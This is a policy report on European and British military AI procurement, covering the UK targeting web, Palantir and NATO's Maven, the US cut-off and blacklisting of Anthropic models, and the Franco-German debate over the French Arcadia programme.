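The plan names no general-purpose language model for Project Frontier or for the agentic AI planned for the ministry's office work. In one recorded official use of AI for writing, it helped officials produce the cover page and foreword of JSP 936, while humans wrote the rules. Those rules warn that large language models can mislead operators with wrong but believable answers.

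### What works by late 2026

The first version of the web was tested in Norway with the UK Commando Force, and in March 2026 Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin promised an "incremental uplift" by the end of the year, Rozouvan reported. The web also needs a cloud for secret data that all the services can use, and in June the Ministry of Defence expected a first version of that cloud later in 2026. Even if the ministry meets its 2027 date for the web, it will deliver an early version, because it has scheduled full operating capability for some time between 2030 and 2035. It plans to spend at least another £17 billion on the web and the backbone together in that period.

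*The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the London defence institute RUSI on 3 November 2026, is a fairly positive assessment. RUSI found strong foundations overall and significant progress in both the concept and the technical integration. It also found gaps, and it wants the ministry to give the web's leaders more authority over budgets, fix shortages of digital skills, publish the technical design and standards so that companies know what to build, and test the connections in exercises of realistic size. These gaps are basic, and the first version of the web is due by the end of 2026.

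The Army's Project Asgard, which is unrelated to the French supercomputer of the same name, is further along. It links drones, armoured vehicles, AI and weapons so that soldiers can find and hit targets at longer range. The ministry first announced it in October 2024, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*. Soldiers tried parts of it in Estonia in May 2025, during an exercise to which Britain sent more than 2,500 troops. In May 2026, the Army used the targeting web as part of Asgard in another exercise, Arrcade Strike, which involved hundreds of soldiers.

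By June 2026 the Army had spent more than £100 million on Asgard, and British forces in Estonia were using its approach. Asgard is therefore further along than France's Arcadia, which isn't yet in service. The Ministry of Defence says Asgard is reducing the time those forces take to detect a target, decide and strike, but its account includes no before-and-after times or count of false targets. The ministry also expects the Army to become "ten times more lethal", without explaining how to measure that.

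### Palantir

In December 2025 the ministry gave Palantir a £240 million contract without competition. MPs from several parties demanded to know how it had reached the decision. British law requires departments to publish a contract within 90 days or state publicly why they are withholding it. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reports that the ministry did neither. The ministry posted a note that a redacted copy was available on request, and later blamed an administrative error.

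Palantir was also advising the ministry on how to buy software around the same time. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, used freedom of information requests to show that the company had led a private review of the subject. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir's British business, presented it to a defence minister in February 2026. The review's recommendations included cutting paperwork, relaxing the ministry's scrutiny of new deals and expanding existing contracts without fresh competition. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright, and later reported significant progress on carrying them out.

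Some of this advice is sensible for any software company, and small British firms also complain about paperwork. But a rule that lets the ministry expand contracts without competition most benefits companies that already hold large ones. Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption called for the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, to examine whether the ministry was following its rules on conflicts of interest.

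Britain's dependence on Palantir extends beyond defence. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, counted at least £992 million that the British government had spent or agreed to spend with the company by October 2026. He also reported that Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer, was under growing pressure to block the contracts.

### The case for an ally, and the doubts

The ministry's policies contain two arguments for buying from companies like Palantir. The first is the 2022 preference for existing commercial products. An army that wants better targeting software within a year can't wait for a new company to build it. The second is the need to work with allies. JSP 936 argues that shared standards and trust in each other's AI help allied commanders act faster, and the government wants the targeting web to work with NATO's systems. NATO's purchase of Maven strengthens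 this second argument for Palantir in particular.

Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, accepts that America offers the most advanced defence technology and that Britain loses some sovereignty by using it. He argues that Britain can still develop its own AI without giving up its autonomy or the alliance. POST warns that dependence on international technology companies can undermine national autonomy and create a security risk. The Ministry of Defence calls the targeting web "sovereign" in its investment plan, but doesn't specify which layer is sovereign. The plan's entry for the secret cloud names no supplier, so it is unclear who will run the computing site and whose chips it will use.

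The ministry can point to suppliers other than Palantir. It describes Asgard as drawing on competing AI suppliers, including companies new to defence, and the robotics company ARX took part in the Estonian exercise. Forces News' *UK Commandos get AI-powered mission software* reports that the Royal Marines will get software from a British start-up, which uses AI to combine the views from their own and their partners' drones and sensors. The risk is that many small suppliers end up connecting to one large American platform, which would then be hard to replace because all the connections would have to be rebuilt.

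Slow delivery is an older complaint. POST found the Digital Backbone running behind schedule, and any delay there can hold up the web. Forces News' *Lack of MOD procurement reform absolutely influenced defence spending, says MP* reported that Mike Martin, a member of the Commons Defence Committee, wants the ministry to overhaul its late and over-budget programmes before it gets more money. Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director, answered for the ministry in Forces News' *Change needed, but progress being made to procure kit for Armed Forces*, saying it aims to cut the time that major programmes take by two thirds. That would reduce the average from 6.5 years to a little over two. RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* is sceptical of such goals because they need a change of culture that the ministry has consistently struggled to make.

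### Whether a human must always choose the target

Britain's position on human involvement may soon change. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that ministers were re-examining it, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but also that Britain must be able to take the human out "when required". Britain doesn't currently use lethal weapons that act without human involvement, according to POST.

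Critics already thought the existing policy was too loose. After the ministry awarded a round of AI targeting contracts, Computer Weekly reported that Drone Wars UK, a research and campaign group, had called the ministry's assurances "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The group's director, Chris Cole, argued that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will lead to more civilian deaths. The claim about deaths needs evidence about particular systems, since software that identifies targets better could also prevent some mistakes. The criticism of the wording is stronger, because "context-appropriate" involvement gives outsiders no way to tell when the ministry has broken its own policy.

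Burnham's government has since strengthened its commitment to military AI, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). The government also inherited the June plan's promise to publish a new approach to defence AI, with clear policies on dependable and responsible use. Those policies could settle the question Carns raised if they state when a machine may choose a target and who can authorise it.

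## Should European forces rely on American AI or build their own?

Britain buys American software for its forces, and France is building a replacement for some of it. Germany has turned down Palantir for its own military cloud, although German officers serve in NATO headquarters that use Maven. These governments disagree partly because some fear that Washington could cut them off, while others care more about getting software that works this year or that their allies can also use. German officials also worry that French software would leave them as dependent as American software does.

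### Could Washington switch it off?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nachez, in *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls on a large language model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees (Inquirer, *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*, 2026), and the company responded by switching off both models for all customers worldwide.

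Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the shutdown confirmed some of Europe's worst fears, because Washington had in effect used a "kill switch". The shutdown was temporary, but a headquarters that relied on either model to sort intelligence would have lost access to it late on a Friday night, European time.

The order applied at the model layer, and it worked so quickly because Anthropic hosts these models on computers that it controls. The effect of a cut-off depends on how an army runs its software:

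| How the army runs the software | The day after a cut-off | A year later | Who can read the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier hosts it | It stops | The army needs a replacement | The supplier, and any authority that can compel the supplier |
| Closed software on the army's own computers | It keeps working, unless the licence needs an online check | No security fixes, new features or visits from the supplier's engineers | The army, and any supplier staff it lets in |
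| An open-weight model on the army's own computers | It keeps working | The army's engineers can maintain and retrain it, if it has enough of them | The army |

All three arrangements depend on a supply of chips. A ministry can also combine them, for example by running a map application on its own server that sends reports to a hosted model for summarising. If the hosted model were cut off, the map would still be available but the summaries would stop. A buyer who asks only where the application runs would miss the dependence on the hosted model.

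American law raises a separate concern about data. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when they store it abroad. In *Amendement N°731 (Rect)* (2026), a proposed change to the military spending law, the French deputy Cormier-Bouligeon cites the act and warns that NATO's purchase of Maven creates a lasting dependence on a supplier under American jurisdiction.

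The reply is that a company can hand over only data it can reach. Palantir says it can't read customers' data without instruction, and if a customer's computers have no outside connection, the company may have no way to reach the data. The weak point is then the supplier's staff, who come in to install and repair systems. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the Bundeswehr's cyber service, called it "unthinkable" at present to give industry personnel access to national datasets, according to Grosswald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project*. Taken literally, his objection would also exclude a European supplier's engineers.

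Robert Brüll, writing in Defence Matters, argues that whoever owns the code, the architecture or the encryption keys owns the system. He would accept American products if their makers had to manufacture, store and maintain them in Europe, but he doubts this will happen soon. Brüll runs FibreCoat, a German company that sells materials to defence customers, so he stands to gain if buyers prefer European suppliers. He is still right about the keys, because an army that has a program but not the keys to unlock or update it doesn't fully control it.

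### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also restrict how a government uses its AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion.

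On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon either.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In late August Rita Lin, a judge in San Francisco, found one designation illegal because the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI (Fortune, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal, and as of mid-October 2026 the exclusion stood.

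European commentators have based their conclusions about dependence mainly on the export order in June. The Pentagon dispute supports a somewhat different lesson, that European buyers can't assume a model's terms of use will last. A European parliament might like Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons and want its own forces to buy a model with such a ban. But the American government is a bigger customer and was willing to punish the company over it. The surveillance limit at issue protected Americans, so it would offer Europeans little reassurance.

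The dispute also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to replace a model. The Pentagon's technology chief told reporters that the department had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, three months after the order, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon had several other American suppliers to choose from. A European ministry that had built its tools around one hosted model would probably need longer.

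### "No real competitor"

Supporters of American AI say it is better and available now. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a French officer who leads NATO's transformation command, told Politico that Palantir had "no real competitor" able to deliver similar capabilities fast enough (reported in The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*). NATO wanted a finished product that the United States already used, and the purchase took about six months. Cormier-Bouligeon, who dislikes the result, says the software was running at NATO's military headquarters within thirty days. A NATO representative told Rozouvan that nine member countries were already using it (*NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*).

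Speed is a strong argument for buying American software at the application layer, but NATO had Maven in a month and then needed more than a year to connect and approve it. In August 2025, five months after the purchase, Colonel Arnel David, the officer in charge of Maven at NATO, said that an exercise later that year would be his command's "first real test" of it, according to *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports that by June 2026 his team had connected 15 other systems and users had built nearly 50 applications on the platform, but full security accreditation was still a few weeks away. A European replacement would face the same work after delivery, and Arcadia won't enter service before the end of 2027.

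Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told the German newspaper Bild that Germany's refusal to consider his company was "conversations about witchcraft". He argued that its software had proved itself on every serious battlefield. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*, which reports the interview, agrees that the technology plainly works and says that Germany objects to depending on an American company.

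AFCEA cites reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. That is good evidence that the software can supply targets very quickly and that an army trusts it enough to act on them. Judging its accuracy would also require knowing how many of those targets it identified correctly.

Vandier's position is more moderate than his best-known remark. He blames Europe's weakness on decades of underinvestment in cloud computing and chips, and thinks the realistic aim for now is control over data, intellectual property and decisions about sharing information. He also says European competitors must prove they can deliver quickly. Brüll complains that European procurement often overlooks the start-ups that might do so. If both are right, these start-ups often miss out on the first large order they need to prove they can deliver.

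### How good is Mistral's best model?

Maven's lead as an application doesn't show which models are best. On 6 October 2026, Mistral released its most ambitious model, Mistral Large 4, which is open-weight and has a trillion parameters. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that the model moved France to third place, behind the United States and China, in a ranking of countries by the intelligence of their frontier models.

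On that measure, the leading American and Chinese models are ahead. A ranking of countries doesn't show how far behind third place is. Mistral itself presents Large 4 as leading-edge among open-weight models, which is a smaller claim than matching the best American models, most of which are closed. Saillofest found the publicity around the launch more spectacular than the technical side. Whether Mistral makes frontier models is still disputed.

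Even a precise score would be a poor guide for an army. General benchmarks mostly consist of mathematics, programming and science problems with known answers, while a headquarters has to deal with abbreviations, late and contradictory reports, and an enemy trying to deceive it. A unit that has lost its connection also can't use a hosted model, however well it scores.

Benchmarks also tend to report one overall score, such as a physics exam result, which doesn't show the kinds of error that matter in targeting. Suppose drones photograph 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. A model that recognises 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else would find 19 launchers and raise 49 false alarms. A more cautious model that recognises 85% and wrongly flags 1% would find 17 launchers and raise about 10 false alarms. The first model is better if analysts have time to check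 68 pictures and a missed launcher could destroy a city block, but the second is safer if there is only one tired analyst with two minutes to check them.

General ability matters more for some military work, such as writing software, finding security flaws and comparing long documents. These tasks are close to what benchmarks test, so the American lead probably carries over to them. An army could reasonably use a strong American model for unclassified programming and a weaker open-weight one, fine-tuned on its own reports, for secret intelligence.

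### One product or common standards?

Allied armies must exchange orders, positions and target data during a battle. Colonel David wants to use Maven to link sensors and weapons across many countries, and says it already gives NATO its most advanced control over who can see which data. If all the allies used Maven, they would share one set of definitions and permissions and have to translate far less between systems.

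The alternative is for each country to choose its own software and follow common data standards. If each of NATO's 32 members built a separate connection to every other member, the alliance would need 496 connections. With a common standard, each member would need only one connection to the standard, for a total of 32.

Translating data into a shared standard can lose information, though. One system might record a vehicle as "tank, 70% likely", while the standard allows only "confirmed" or "unconfirmed". The allied officer who receives "unconfirmed" can't tell a strong suspicion from a wild guess. Standards also take years to negotiate, and software companies add features faster than the standards can cover them. If every force used the same product, they would avoid much of this trouble, but a flaw or a cut-off would affect all of them at once.

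NATO doesn't require its members to buy Maven for their national forces. According to Particle.news' *NATO Mobility Chief Praises Palantir’s Maven Smart as Germany Splits on Adoption*, Lieutenant General Kai Rohrschneider, a German officer in NATO, called Maven's military value enormous but said members may choose other software if they make sure it connects to NATO's. France can therefore consider alternatives, and General Justel has asked whether it should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for something else.

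Palantir replies that Maven is open too. Companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have connected their products to it, and in June 2026 NATO's innovation programme picked ten more European prototypes from 425 applicants. This gives small European firms a way into NATO. But, as in Britain, it risks tying many suppliers to one American platform at the application layer, and Palantir can change the interface they connect to. A shared standard would let any member replace its own system without disrupting the others.

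### The German objection to Arcadia

France presents Arcadia as the European answer, but its neighbours have been slower to accept that. The dispute began in Brussels. In 2026 the European Commission invited member states to propose defence "projects of common interest", a status that can bring EU money. Arcadia was one of nine proposals. On 3 July the Commission recommended five, each with at least 15 participating countries.

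Arcadia was not among them. The European Commission's *Proposition de décision d’exécution du Conseil* (2026) says Arcadia and three other projects were held back because their aims were unclear and they lacked maturity, including in how far they brought together different companies and technologies. The Commission saw strong potential in all four. They may apply again, and may receive EU money for further development in the meantime.

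Two weeks later, when Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz met in Germany, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) agreed to "examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone", using AI and cloud products from both countries. The council's declaration mentions Arcadia only as an example, next to "comparable German solutions", although The Next Web described it as the starting point. The two governments set no budget or date. In June their *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) had excluded defence, on the grounds that it is each state's own responsibility.

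The German reservations became public on 3 September, when Politico reported on internal government notes. According to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, German officials feared swapping an American dependence for a French one. They wanted to keep work with Arcadia from undermining Germany's own data-integration platform for the Bundeswehr, about which almost nothing is public. They accepted that whatever Germany builds will have to exchange information with Arcadia.

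According to the notes, the Commission had initially set aside €3.3 million in grants for Arcadia, and France tried and failed to keep them. The sum was trivial next to France's own budget for defence AI. The status would have mattered more to Paris, because it would have helped to sell Arcadia to other countries as a European project.

German officials object that Arcadia's data and technology come only from French companies. They count Airbus among these, although it is partly German and the German state owns shares in it. The objection is stronger for the model and application layers. If Mistral's models and Thales's software became the core of a German headquarters, Berlin would need French companies for every major change. The collapse of the joint fighter jet project in June probably made that dependence less attractive. Merz called the collapse a "sobering reality", according to the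 German Federal Government's *Working together to build a secure Europe* (2026).

Catherine Vautrin, the French armed forces minister, made the French case to the Senate in June. She described Arcadia as a sovereign alternative to Maven that would meet NATO's standards and work alongside other systems. The open architecture that Justel wants supports the same case. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project's shortlist included about ten manufacturers from several countries, so the supply chain may be less French than Berlin thinks.

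These answers deal with connections and suppliers, but not with who would decide what gets built next, which is what a junior partner usually worries about. Germany already has one precedent for a better deal, because it owns the code from Helsing's MissionOSBw and may adapt it. If France offered Germany the same rights to Arcadia's code, and Germany ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it would still want French updates but could manage for a long time without them.

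### What governments have decided so far

The clearest moves away from Palantir have come from domestic intelligence services, which need software to search and combine large collections of records. Germany's service, the BfV, chose the French company ChapsVision over Palantir in May 2026. *Germany chooses EU analytics company over US-based Palantir* (Biggs, 2026) reports that ChapsVision's ArgonOS software runs locally, without a cloud connection. In June the French service, the DGSI, announced that it would also replace Palantir with ArgonOS, only six months after renewing its Palantir contract. The German choice is in tension with Berlin's complaint about Arcadia, since it shows that one part of the German state will accept French software for very sensitive data when it runs on German machines.

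In April, Daum confirmed that the Bundeswehr would not select Palantir for its planned military cloud and AI project. The decision covers only that national project and doesn't remove Maven from the NATO commands where Germans serve. The lower house of the Dutch parliament has called for a European alternative to Palantir within two years, but a purchase is still some way off.

The Assemblée nationale rejected an amendment by Cormier-Bouligeon, dated 29 April 2026, that would have given priority to command AI systems designed, developed and operated in France or another EU country. The amendment, which he worked on with the consultancy Helio Advisory, would also have reserved €500 million for command AI between 2026 and 2030 and required an annual report. Deputies may have objected to the budget or the report, so the vote doesn't show that they were content with American software.

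Two months later, Vautrin achieved part of this without them by declaring defence AI an essential security interest. The declaration covers AI in systems that allow the use or suppression of force, and the ministry expects it to cut some purchases from months to weeks. The Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) sets the goal of controlling the dependencies that France accepts. This is more modest than eliminating them all, which the ministry could hardly promise when its own supercomputer runs on Nvidia processors.
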